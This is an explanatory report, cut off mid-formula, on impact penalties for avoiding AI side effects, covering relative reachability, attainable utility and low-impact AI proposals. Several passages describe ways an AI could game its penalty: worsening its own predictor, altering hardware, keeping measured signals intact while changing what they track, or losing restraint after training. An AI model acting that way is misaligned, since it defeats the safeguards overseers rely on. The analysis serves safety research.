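# How an AI agent's representation of the world shapes its side-effect avoidance and impact minimisation

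## What side effects and impact penalties are

In AI safety, a side effect is a change that an AI agent causes but that was neither part of its task nor necessary for it. An impact penalty is one proposed remedy, in which the designer subtracts from the agent's reward an amount that grows with how much the agent changes the world. The usual example is a cleaning robot that has to cross an office with a vase on the shortest path. The robot's reward depends only on how soon it reaches the other side, so it drives into the vase and breaks it. Even a robot that predicted the breakage perfectly would take the same path, because breaking the vase does not reduce its reward.

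The example of the robot and the vase comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, who listed side effects among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. They argued that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so an agent optimising it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

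In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) add a second example to the vase, an agent whose task is to make an omelette. Both agents break something irreversibly, but the robot could avoid the vase by taking a little longer, whereas nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. A useful rule has to deter breaking the vase and allow breaking the eggs. A flat prohibition on ever making the starting state unreachable can't do this, because it rules out the omelette however large the reward for making one.

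Some definitions are narrower. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) reserves the term "negative side effects" for undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. A penalty on all change does not distinguish undesired effects from welcome ones, so it uses impact as a proxy for harm. This assumes, as Amodei and colleagues explain, that the environment is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to do harm than good. They concede that a side effect everyone likes does not need to be avoided.

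### Why a designer cannot list what should stay the same

A designer can give an agent a negative reward for breaking a vase, but would have to do the same for many other things, such as the electrical sockets and the walls.

Researchers in logic-based AI met a related difficulty in the 1960s, the frame problem, which is how to describe what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two formulas: an object is blue after someone paints it blue, and an object is in the garden after someone moves it there. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, the formulas entail that it is in the garden but not that it is blue, because they do not rule out that moving an object changes its colour. The obvious fix is to add a "frame axiom" for each property that an action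 does not affect. But M actions and N properties require almost M × N axioms, so even a modest world of 100 actions and 1,000 properties needs close to 100,000.

Logicians have more or less solved this technical version by formalising a default that a property stays as it was unless there is evidence that the action changes it. That default helps an agent predict what *will* stay the same, but not decide what *should*. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, connect the two questions by splitting the reward into one part for the task and another for how the agent should treat its environment whatever the task is. Designers find the first part relatively easy to specify, since they are building the agent for that task. The second part has to cover everything else that could happen, and Lindner and colleagues regard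 a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation to it. In effect, the penalty is a second default, about value, that the agent should leave things as they are unless changing them helps the task enough.

Any such default depends on which properties are used to count changes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this with an invented property: a particle is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is switched on. Switching the fridge on or off therefore changes an astronomical number of particles, and an impact penalty that counted fridgeons would treat this as a far greater disturbance than breaking a vase. It is not obvious what principle would exclude fridgeons but include vases, and the encyclopedia treats the wider question of what is relevant to what as still open.

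### The Markov decision process

Most work on impact penalties uses a standard mathematical model of an agent in an environment, the Markov decision process. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by five components:

- a set of states, where a state describes how things are at one moment;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the agent's action;
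- a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

At every step the agent receives the state and chooses an action by a rule called its policy. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If transitions and rewards both meet this condition, and neither changes over time, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. A more general policy may use the whole history of states, actions and rewards.

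The robot prefers shorter routes because the discount factor, γ, makes later rewards worth less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview that shares its main title with Ding's thesis, gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 at the start if the agent reaches it in 15 steps, and 0.99¹⁷ = 0.84 if it takes 17. If going around the vase adds those two steps, it reduces the reward's value by about 0.02. When nothing in the reward depends on the vase, that difference is enough to make the robot take the shorter route.

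Krakovna and colleagues add a special action, the no-op, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. This action defines what it means for the agent to do nothing.

### The general form of the penalty

With these parts in place, Krakovna and colleagues write the total reward at each step as

*r*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) − β · *d*(*sₜ₊₁*; *s′ₜ₊₁*)

The first term, *r*, is the task reward for taking action *aₜ* in state *sₜ*. In the second term, *sₜ₊₁* is the state that actually follows, and *s′ₜ₊₁* is the baseline state the designer compares it with. The baseline could be the state in which the agent started, or the state that would have followed if it had done nothing. The deviation measure *d* quantifies the difference between the two states, for instance by counting altered objects or the options that the change has closed off. The factor β sets how heavily impact is weighed against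 task reward. Lindner and colleagues use the same form, with λ in place of β, and find that it covers most proposals in the literature.

The baseline is an input to the formula, so it has to be supplied separately. For this reason, Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, list a prediction model as a separate requirement, alongside a default world and a measure of impact. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment in their experiments to calculate the results of a no-op, but a robot in a real office would have to estimate them.

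A single value of β can deter an agent from breaking the vase but still let it break eggs for an omelette. Suppose the robot's goal reward is raised from 1 to 100, so that the path through the vase is worth 86 and the detour 84. Suppose also that the omelette is worth 50 and no omelette is worth 0. Let *d* be 1 if the agent has broken something and 0 otherwise, and assume the penalty is applied only once.

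| β | Through the vase | Round the vase | Omelette | No omelette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 84 | 49 | 0 |
| 10 | 76 | 84 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 26 | 84 | −10 | 0 |

Any β between 2 and 50 gives the behaviour the designer wanted. At β = 1 the robot still breaks the vase, and at β = 60 the cook leaves the eggs alone and makes nothing.

This calculation does not identify the eggs as intended and the vase as unintended. The penalty β separates the two cases only because the robot gains little from the shortcut and a lot from using the eggs. If the detour took 28 steps instead of 17, its value would drop to about 75, and a robot with β = 10 would go through the vase again. The result also depends on how the designer describes the kitchen. If the omelette takes three eggs and the state has a variable for each egg, *d* is 3 and the omelette is worth making only if β is below about 17. If the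 state instead has a single variable for whether the egg box is untouched, *d* is 1 and the limit remains 50.

Finding a good β is also difficult. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 in each of their gridworlds, which are small simulated boards of squares. They kept the value that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which the agent did not observe. This is a fair way to compare penalties in the laboratory, but a designer who could write down such a measure for a real task would have little need for an impact penalty.

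### Snapshots, timelines and counterfactuals

The formula compares two states, which are snapshots of the world. An agent can represent more than snapshots, and what it represents limits which facts about impact a penalty can depend on.

A snapshot describes the office at one moment. Comparing this afternoon's snapshot with this morning's shows whether the vase broke, but not what broke it or when. A snapshot can also be taken too early to show the damage. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it will fall off the end two steps later. A snapshot taken just after the agent's action shows the vase intact.

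A timeline is a whole course of events, past and future, so it includes both the fall and the setting down, in order. Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan may count as unchanging or as constantly changing, depending on how the designer represents the state and measures distance. Snapshots that record the angle of the blades differ from one moment to the next, but in a timeline the spinning is a single steady pattern.

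A counterfactual is what would have happened if the agent had acted differently or not at all, and it helps show whether the agent made a difference. If the robot knocked the vase over just before a cat would have, the snapshots and the timeline of what actually happened may not show that the vase would have fallen anyway.

"Snapshot" and "timeline" refer to how much of a course of events a description covers, and "counterfactual" refers to which course it describes, so a counterfactual can be a single state or an entire timeline. Suppose the robot breaks the vase at step 3, the cat would have broken it at step 10, and someone assesses the damage at step 20, scoring 1 for each step at which the vase differs from the baseline.

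- Against the starting snapshot, the vase has changed, and the score is 1.
- Against the counterfactual snapshot for step 20, the score is 0, because by then the vase would have been broken in any case.
- Against the counterfactual timeline, step by step, the score is 7, one for each step from 3 to 9 at which a vase would have been standing and was not.

All three numbers are correct. The first measures whether the vase has changed, the second whether the office is different because the robot was there, and the third how much vase-time the robot destroyed. Krakovna and colleagues already use counterfactual timelines in one of their penalties. They call these timelines inaction rollouts, meaning the sequences of states that would follow if the agent did nothing from a given state on.

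The richer representations require more of the agent. It needs adequate sensors to build a snapshot, and memory and prediction as well to build a timeline. A counterfactual requires a model of events that never take place, and no later observation of the office will directly confirm that the cat would have jumped.

### Two kinds of agent

In this report, a reinforcement learning agent learns from reward in an environment with a fixed set of actions, such as moving one step in any of four directions or doing nothing (a no-op). In the gridworlds above, it receives the state itself. A language-model agent acts by writing text, including calls to software tools. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides this output into plain text, which doesn't change the environment, and tool actions, which fetch information or change the environment.

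Their survey is about training such agents with reinforcement learning, so the two kinds can share a training method. They differ in what each is given and what it keeps track of. A language-model agent usually sees only part of its environment, so *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) has it choose each action from its history of observations and actions. This difference is one of degree. The 2024 overview treats the Markov decision process as the special case in which the agent observes the full world state, and gives the example of a robot that is looking at a door but could be in any of several places.

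The word "state" can also change its meaning between the two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents text generation as a Markov decision process in which the state is the prompt plus every token (a word or piece of a word) written so far, and each action adds one token. This state records only text, so it includes a vase only if someone has mentioned one. A command to delete a file and a command to read it each add a few tokens to this state.

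## Which features of the world count as changed

The designer of an impact penalty has to choose which features of the world to describe, and the simplest way is to list them.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) prices the actions of AI agents, much as an insurer would, by considering changes to external components named in a contract, such as financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties, legal commitments and security permissions. An action has side effects if it makes the likely next state of at least one named component different from what it would be after a no-op, and the agent cannot undo the change freely and at once, within time and cost limits set by the contract. The paper's examples include refunds and emails. Internal reasoning and token generation carry no price.

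A short list of features suits a contract because both parties can check it. But the agent can change anything left off the list without penalty, and few contracts will list incidental objects such as a vase.

### A list of billions

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose describing the world by so many unrelated variables that a powerful AI could not do anything drastic without disturbing some of them. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They would want millions of such variables, if not billions, to constrain a superintelligent AI. *The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012), an earlier sketch of the idea, suggested variables such as the volume of sewage pumped through every city and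 the ticket prices of travelling circuses.

The variables do not have to matter in themselves. Few people care how bright the South Pole is at night, but an AI that covered Antarctica with factories would change it. To escape the penalty, a harmful plan would have to leave every variable roughly as it would otherwise have been, so Armstrong and Levinstein expect loopholes to become much harder to find as the list grows. They concede that an AI already in control of the world could set every variable to any value, so the penalty has to deter the AI before it gains that control.

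The values of all the variables in a world *w* form a vector, *V_w*. Two worlds with the same vector count as the same, however much they differ in other ways. This is called coarse-graining, and it sorts all possible worlds into cells, each made up of the worlds that share a vector.

Armstrong and Levinstein need the cells because they compare the future if the AI is on (the event X) with the future if nobody ever succeeded in switching it on (¬X), which is only one of several possible comparisons. A fully detailed world either contains the running AI or does not, so its probability is zero under one of the two conditions. A cell can contain worlds of both kinds. The penalty is then

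*R* = max over *w* of |P(*V_w* | X) − P(*V_w* | ¬X)|

For each cell, the AI estimates how likely the world is to end up there with the AI on and with it off, and takes the difference. *R* is the largest of these differences. The AI maximises *u* − μ*R*, where *u* is the value of the task, which has an upper limit, and μ plays the same role as β did earlier.

The variables serve only to define the cells, so nobody has to measure them. They do not need exact definitions either. The Shanghai closing numbers could be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire, even in worlds without a stock exchange. This makes the list easier to write, but it could also let an AI preserve the measurements while changing the things they measure, a problem that *The mathematics of reduced impact* had already pointed out. An AI that controlled the signal on the wire could close the stock exchange and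 keep the world in the same cell.

### What happens to the penalty as the list grows

The formula gives odd results when the list gets longer. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate this and does not come from Armstrong and Levinstein.

Suppose the list has one variable, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 if the AI is off. The AI's plan raises the probability of a 1 from 0.50 to 0.52. The probability of each of the two cells changes by 0.02, so *R* is 0.02. If the list gains a second variable that is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, is independent of the first and is unaffected by the AI, there are four cells. The probability of each changes from 0.25 to either 0.26 or 0.24, so *R* is 0.01, although the AI has done the same thing. With *n* variables in total, of which the AI affects only the first, *R* is 0.02/2ⁿ⁻¹.

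The total variation distance, another way to compare the two sets of probabilities, is half the sum of the gaps over all the cells. It stays at 0.02 because each new variable doubles the number of cells and halves the gap in each.

| Variables on the list | What the AI does | Largest gap, *R* | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shifts one from 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | shifts one from 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
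| 11 | shifts one from 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.00002 | 0.02 |
| 30 | fixes the values of 10 | 0.000001 | 0.999 |
| 30 | fixes the values of all 30 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

An AI that controls a third of the variables on a long list gets a far smaller *R* than one that nudges the only variable on a short list. Adding variables was supposed to tighten the constraint, but under this formula it loosens the constraint for every plan that doesn't control nearly all of them. A designer could compensate by raising μ, but μ would have to double with each added variable to keep the penalty for the small nudge constant. Real variables are neither fair nor independent, so the decline in *R* would be less regular. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could work, and the 2012 article summed the gaps over all cells, which gives twice the total variation distance.

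Total variation fails in a different way if the representation includes a variable that records whether the AI is on. No cell then contains both worlds where the AI is on and worlds where it is off, so the total variation distance is 1 whatever the AI does. Every plan gets the same penalty, so the penalty has no effect on which plan the AI chooses. The largest gap isn't fixed at 1, but it becomes the highest probability of any single cell, with the AI on or off, so it measures how predictable the two futures are rather than how much they differ.

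Armstrong and Levinstein therefore exclude variables too closely tied to whether the AI is on. They would leave out the AI's own electricity consumption but could include the whole county's, if the AI's share is too small to detect against normal variation. Even an imperfect indicator can make it hard to tell plans apart. If an indicator reads "on" 90% of the time when the AI is on and 10% of the time when the AI is off, the total variation distance is at least 0.8 for every plan, which leaves a range of only 0.2 to separate a harmless plan from a catastrophic one.

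Armstrong and Levinstein note that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is infinite here because the AI is certain to be off in one distribution and cannot be off in the other. They suggest looking for a bounded measure. That would avoid the infinity but may not be enough, since total variation is also bounded and still stays at its maximum.

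### How much the AI's existence tells an observer

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose measures that do not start from a list of physical variables. One rests on the idea that if an AI has little impact, learning whether it was on should tell you little about anything you might care about. They take a large set 𝒰 of utility functions, each of which scores possible worlds by a different standard, and a large set ℱ of facts about the world. The penalty is the largest difference that X makes to any expected score, whichever of the facts are already known:

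*R* = max |E(*u′* | *S*, X) − E(*u′* | *S*, ¬X)|, for *u′* in 𝒰 and *S* a subset of ℱ

The positions of individual atoms don't affect this measure as long as no utility function in the set depends on them. But choosing the utility functions amounts to choosing features again. If 𝒰 contained every way of scoring the vectors *V* from 0 to 1, and no other facts were known, this *R* would be exactly the total variation distance. Armstrong and Levinstein also need the same exclusion as before, so they leave out utility functions that depend directly on X. They suggest letting an AI pick a set that probably contains whatever humans may care about. That leaves the AI with part of the problem of working out human values, which the penalty was meant to avoid.

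Armstrong and Levinstein also propose measuring impact by detectability. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them remains today, they probably had very little impact. For an AI, the two imagine an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. It receives a random fraction ρ of all the data about the world at some later time, perhaps fifty years on, and compares how probable that data is with the AI on and with it off. The measure, which the paper calls *R*, is the smallest ρ at which the expected ratio of the two probabilities exceeds 10. A larger *R* means a smaller impact, so a designer would have to reverse it, for instance by using 1 − *R*, before subtracting it as a penalty.

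Suppose the data consists of a million independent yes-or-no records, each equally likely to go either way without the AI. If the AI shifts the probability of a yes to 0.60 in every record, the reasoner needs 59 records. If it shifts the probability to 0.52, the reasoner needs about 1,440. It is therefore hard to keep revealing variables off a list of billions, since these records reveal the AI together even though each provides little evidence of it.

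Under a detectability measure, an AI scores better by leaving fewer traces, which is not the same as doing less harm. If the AI completely ruins one record and leaves the others alone, a random sample will probably miss the damage until it covers about half the data. But deleting a log file would not be enough to escape the measure, because the reasoner examines the physical world as well as the records people keep. Armstrong and Levinstein worry instead that a reasoner with all the data might always detect the AI, however little it did, so they measure how much data the reasoner needs.

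### Chaos and the saturated penalty

In the discussion under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that physics is too unstable for this approach, because switching a transistor moves electrons and the disturbance spreads into larger and larger effects. Armstrong notes in the article that even the species of a plant in the garden alters the positions of atoms in the sun within eight minutes.

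If an agent's representation of the world includes every particle and counts each one as either affected or unaffected, every action affects everything within its reach. Measuring how far each particle has moved helps at first, because breaking a vase moves more matter than stepping around it. But in a chaotic system such as the weather, small differences grow, so the air eventually differs from the baseline as much after the agent takes a step as after it blows up a building. The impact penalty is then saturated, meaning that it is at its maximum for every action and no longer distinguishes between them.

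For the office robot, going through the vase was worth 86 and going round it 84. If both routes get the maximum penalty of 1 because they stir the air, and standing still gets 0, the robot breaks the vase when β is below 86 and stays where it is when β is above 86. No value of β makes it take the detour. If standing still also gets a penalty of 1, because the robot's circuits are running, the robot breaks the vase at every β.

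Lindner and colleagues describe the same dilemma and add that it depends on which actions the environment is sensitive to. A penalty that reacts strongly to typical actions, such as moving, stops the agent from working at all, while one that reacts strongly to an atypical action, such as firing a weapon, interferes with its work much less.

#### Counting only foreseeable impact

Armstrong and Levinstein reply that only foreseeable effects should count. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed the result, but nobody could have predicted in which direction, so the AI's probability for each result was the same with either breakfast. *R* compares those probabilities, so the breakfast adds nothing to it. Bribing the voters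 would have changed the probabilities.

In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, the AI must first estimate the probability of each outcome with and without its action, and only then take the difference. If it estimated the difference directly, chaotic effects would count as changes again, because an AI can be sure that its action will move some hurricane without knowing where to. Lindner and colleagues likewise recommend comparing probabilities averaged over all outside disturbances, rather than two particular courses of events. In 2021 they knew of no method that did so.

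Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, defended the reply against Yudkowsky with a simple model in which a hurricane occurs if an odd number of a million possible small events happen. One of those events is a sneeze, which always changes whether a hurricane occurs. But if even one of the other events is a fair coin toss that the AI cannot predict, the chance of a hurricane is 50% with or without the sneeze. In this model, chaos reduces the foreseeable impact of the sneeze to zero rather than saturating the penalty.

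The commenter wedrifid answered that this 50% reflects only the AI's ignorance, because in the actual world the sneeze still determines whether the hurricane comes. On this view, counting only foreseeable effects wrongly treats harms the AI can't foresee as harms it doesn't cause.

Whether an impact measure detects a harm that the agent can only partly predict depends on which variables the designer includes. Suppose an agent releases a poison that is certain to kill one of a town's million residents, but cannot predict which one. The release lowers each resident's predicted chance of survival by only one in a million, but it raises the predicted number of poisonings in the town from zero to one. The measure therefore misses the harm only if the designer left out the total. If the agent does not know that the substance is poisonous, no choice of variables helps, because its predictions are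 the same with and without the release. The release then gets an impact score of zero, just as a harmless action would.

An AI can also foresee large effects that its designer would not want to prevent. In an example from wedrifid, researchers ask an AI whether a certain program halts. The AI can predict that the answer will prove a theorem, that the theorem will lead to new physics, and that the physics will lead to a new source of energy. Christiano proposed using a coarser description that covers only the world outside a sealed box for the next hour. The researchers would destroy the rest of the computer within that hour and read the answer afterwards, so the answer's consequences would fall outside the description. Yudkowsky replied that all the safety then seemed to come from the time limit and the destruction of the computer, and none from measuring impact. Christiano accepted that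 the answer could still be malicious.

### When the agent's model changes

Christiano's argument relies on the AI being a poor predictor of chaotic events. Armstrong and Levinstein say that the AI's limitations make their approach easier, because probabilities it cannot estimate precisely are likely to be closer together. A restraint that depends on such limitations may weaken as the agent learns.

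The hurricane model gives an idea of how fast this could happen. Suppose that, besides the sneeze, 1,000 events matter, and the AI can predict each of them with 99% confidence. The sneeze then changes the probability of a hurricane by 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. If the AI's confidence rises to 99.99%, the change is 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.82. Only the AI's confidence has changed, but the penalty for the sneeze has gone from almost zero to close to the maximum. If the same happens to most of the agent's actions, the penalty saturates. An agent could therefore behave well throughout training, while its model is simple and treats most things as unconnected, and lose its restraint later as it learns about the connections.

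Lindner and colleagues reject making the agent a worse predictor as a remedy, because an agent that cannot predict the consequences of its actions cannot avoid harmful ones. They consider coarser features instead, since an agent that forecasts an online shop's sales does better with broad totals than with a separate model of every customer. But coarse features such as the weather still respond to small disturbances. An advanced agent may also do better by developing its own features, in which case the designer no longer controls how fine they are.

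A new model can also leave the penalty undefined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes this problem for goals. An agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, or do not appear at all, the goal no longer refers to anything in the model. A penalty on the movement of atoms would have the same problem.

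De Blanc's solution is to translate each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, choosing the translation so that the two models predict each other's behaviour as closely as possible. He tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and discovers that there are five. The best translation his program found matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and the second and fourth new positions with the second and third old ones. It split the new middle position about evenly between the second and third old positions. This translation preserves a goal of standing at the right-hand end.

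An impact penalty would translate less well. Suppose the old model gave a penalty of 1 for moving a box by one position, and the agent now measures each move by the total variation distance between the translated positions. The penalty for moving the box between an end of the corridor and the next position is still 1, but the penalty for moving it to or from the middle is about 0.5. The agent has become less careful with boxes in the middle of the corridor, though nobody chose this change. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large models.

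This is a reason to define penalties on everyday objects rather than on atoms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that human values survive large changes in physics because people do not define them at the level of physics. Someone who learns quantum mechanics still doesn't want the vase broken. An agent with a new model would still need to work out which of its new variables correspond to the vase, but its definition of the penalty would not already have failed. Other researchers avoid this step by denying that impact consists of changes to the state of the world.

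Armstrong and Levinstein also point out that the AI calculates *R* with its own prediction system, which it might be able to modify. Since poor predictions can lower the measured impact, the AI could reduce its penalty by becoming worse at predicting. Arguably, an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too, but Armstrong and Levinstein do not find this fully reassuring. They warn in particular against defining the predictor as the output of a certain piece of hardware, because the AI could then change the definition by physically altering the hardware. Even changes to how the AI processes its inputs before making predictions might alter what a carelessly written penalty measures.

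## What can still be done: reachability and attainable utility

If a robot moves a vase, someone can move it back, but nobody can restore a vase that the robot has smashed. Several impact measures reflect this difference by measuring which states the agent could still bring about afterwards, or how well it could still achieve various goals, instead of counting changed features.

### Unreachability and the box in the corner

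Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state *y* from a state *x* as

reach(*x*; *y*) = max over π of E[γᵣᴺ]

*N* is the number of steps from *x* to *y* under the policy π, E is the expected value, and γᵣ is a discount factor no greater than 1. The maximum means the agent uses the best policy for reaching *y*. With γᵣ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γᵣ is 1, distance doesn't matter, and reachability is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever reaching *y*.

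The simplest penalty of this kind, unreachability, measures how hard it has become to get from the actual state *s* to the baseline state *s′*:

*d_UR*(*s*; *s′*) = 1 − reach(*s*; *s′*)

Without discounting, the penalty applies only to changes that the agent cannot reverse. With discounting, reversible changes also receive small penalties, such as 0.10 for ending up ten steps from the baseline.

Unreachability hits its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking one vase gets the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues show the consequences in a gridworld where a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right and could still push it back. The designer prefers the longer route, but the agent cannot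 return to the exact starting state on either one, because pushing the box back would leave the agent on the other side of it. Both routes therefore get the full penalty of 1, and the agent has no reason to take the longer one. In the experiments, unreachability failed this test with every baseline.

The failure depends partly on what the state includes. If the penalty were based only on the box's position, not the agent's, pushing the box to the right would be reversible and, without discounting, would incur no penalty. Pushing it into the corner would still incur a penalty of 1. Adding detail to the state has the opposite effect. If the state includes a clock, the agent can never return to an earlier state, so a penalty for leaving the starting state is 1 whatever the agent does.

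### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' own proposal, relative reachability, takes every state into account and not just the baseline:

*d_RR*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|𝒮|) Σ max(reach(*s′*; *x*) − reach(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum runs over all states *x* in the set 𝒮, and |𝒮| is the number of states. Each term compares how reachable *x* would have been from the baseline with how reachable it is now, and only a loss of reachability adds to the penalty. If the agent pushes the box into the corner, it can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else. Pushing the box to the right cuts off far fewer states, so the longer route now has the lower penalty.

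Reachability has to be compared state by state, because in a total, gains could offset losses. Empowerment, an older measure, is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and the future state, or roughly how much control the agent has. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could lose access to one state, gain access to another and have the same empowerment as before. A penalty on lost empowerment might therefore not penalise an agent for replacing a dish of sushi with a vase. Relative reachability counts the lost states in full, regardless of any new states the agent can reach.

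Relative reachability also weights all states equally, though people care about some far more than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, which an agent might learn from human feedback. They also note that discounted reachability accounts for the time needed to reach a state but not for other drawbacks of getting there. A state one step away counts as almost fully reachable even if that step carries a huge negative reward.

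### Attainable utility

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set ℛ of auxiliary reward functions, each representing a goal other than the agent's task. The attainable utility of a goal, *V_r*(*s*), is the largest discounted total of the reward *r* that the agent could collect from state *s* if it pursued nothing else. Krakovna and colleagues write the resulting measure as

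*d_AU*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|ℛ|) Σ |*V_r*(*s′*) − *V_r*(*s*)|

with the sum running over the reward functions in ℛ. Pushing the box into the corner lowers the attainable utility of every goal that rewards having the box elsewhere, so this measure also favours the longer route.

Relative reachability and attainable utility are both what Krakovna and colleagues call value-difference measures, which have the general form

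*d_VD*(*s*; *s′*) = Σ *w_x* · *f*(*V_x*(*s′*) − *V_x*(*s*))

Here *x* ranges over a set of things worth preserving, *V_x* measures how well placed the agent is with respect to *x*, *w_x* is the weight given to *x*, and *f* determines which differences count.

| | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| What *x* runs over | all states | the auxiliary reward functions |
| *V_x* | how reachable the state is | the most reward the agent could still collect |
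| *w_x* | 1 divided by the number of states | 1 divided by the number of reward functions |
| *f* | counts losses only | counts gains and losses |

The last row is independent of the others, since a designer can penalise gains as well as losses in reachability, or only losses in attainable utility. Relative reachability is close to a special case of attainable utility, with one auxiliary goal per state and a reward of 1 for reaching it. The values match if the agent can collect that reward only once per episode.

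### What a broken vase costs

The two measures can give very different penalties for the same damage. The following calculation is not from either paper. Suppose a room contains *k* vases that the agent can break but not mend, and everything else is reversible. Reachability is undiscounted, and the baseline is the room with every vase intact.

Each vase is either intact or broken, so *k* vases have 2ᵏ combinations, and the agent can reach all of them from the baseline. Once it has broken *j* vases, it can reach only the 2ᵏ⁻ʲ combinations in which those *j* are broken. The relative reachability penalty is the fraction lost, 1 − 2⁻ʲ, which does not depend on *k*. For attainable utility, let the auxiliary goals be "vase 1 is intact", "vase 2 is intact" and so on, each with a value of 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 if not. The penalty for breaking *j* vases is then *j*/*k*.

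| Vases broken, out of 10 | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |

Under relative reachability, the penalty for each further broken vase is half the penalty for the one before, so an agent that has broken several has little reason to spare the rest. Suppose a robot passes five vases, loses 2 points of reward for each one it goes around, and the designer multiplies the final penalty by β = 10. The robot would lose 10 points by sparing all five vases but only 9.7 by breaking them all, so it breaks them all. With four vases, it would lose 8 points by sparing them and 9.4 by breaking them, so it would spare them all. To protect twenty vases, the designer would need a β of just over 40, and the robot would then lose about 20 points for a single unavoidable breakage.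 Attainable utility needs the same β to protect twenty vases, but the penalty for a single breakage is only about 2 points.

Weighting the states could make relative reachability behave the same way. If the designer gives a weight of 1/*k* to each state in which exactly one vase is intact, and no weight to any other state, the penalty for breaking *j* vases is *j*/*k*. But in these states every vase but one is broken, and hardly anyone would think of them as the states to preserve.

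These figures all depend on the state recording each vase separately. If it records only whether some vase is broken, there are two states, and breaking any vase makes one of them unreachable. Relative reachability then gives a penalty of 0.5 whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. If the state omits vases, the penalty is zero. Attainable utility has the same weakness, because a reward function over states can only reward what the state records. Without separate variables for the vases, the designer cannot write down the goal "vase 7 is intact".

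Relative reachability is hard to compute when the representation has many separate variables, because its exact form needs the reachability of every state from every other. Ten vases, each intact or broken, give 1,024 states and about a million pairs, and a hundred vases give about 10⁶⁰ pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is not tractable beyond gridworlds and suggest using a set of representative states. Attainable utility needs only one value function per auxiliary goal, so a hundred vases with one goal each need a hundred value functions, though each may be hard to learn.

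### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues built attainable utility into a complete method, attainable utility preservation (AUP). They treat reward design as a game in several rounds, in which the designers supply a reward, observe what the agent does and correct the reward. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment in the first round, correcting its reward does not bring the equipment back. The robot should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct reward, which nobody has written down yet. Turner and colleagues propose that an agent can often do this by preserving its ability to pursue many other rewards. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner described the aim as an agent that can be unaware of the true human goal and still be well placed to pursue it later.

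The AUP penalty applies to actions. For each auxiliary reward function *Rᵢ*, let *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the expected discounted total of *Rᵢ* if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and from then on pursues *Rᵢ* as well as it can. With ∅ as the no-op,

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

Multiplying a reward function by ten does not change which policy is best for it, but it would multiply its share of this penalty by ten. So that the overall size of the auxiliary rewards does not matter, Turner and colleagues divide by

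Scale(*s*) = Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

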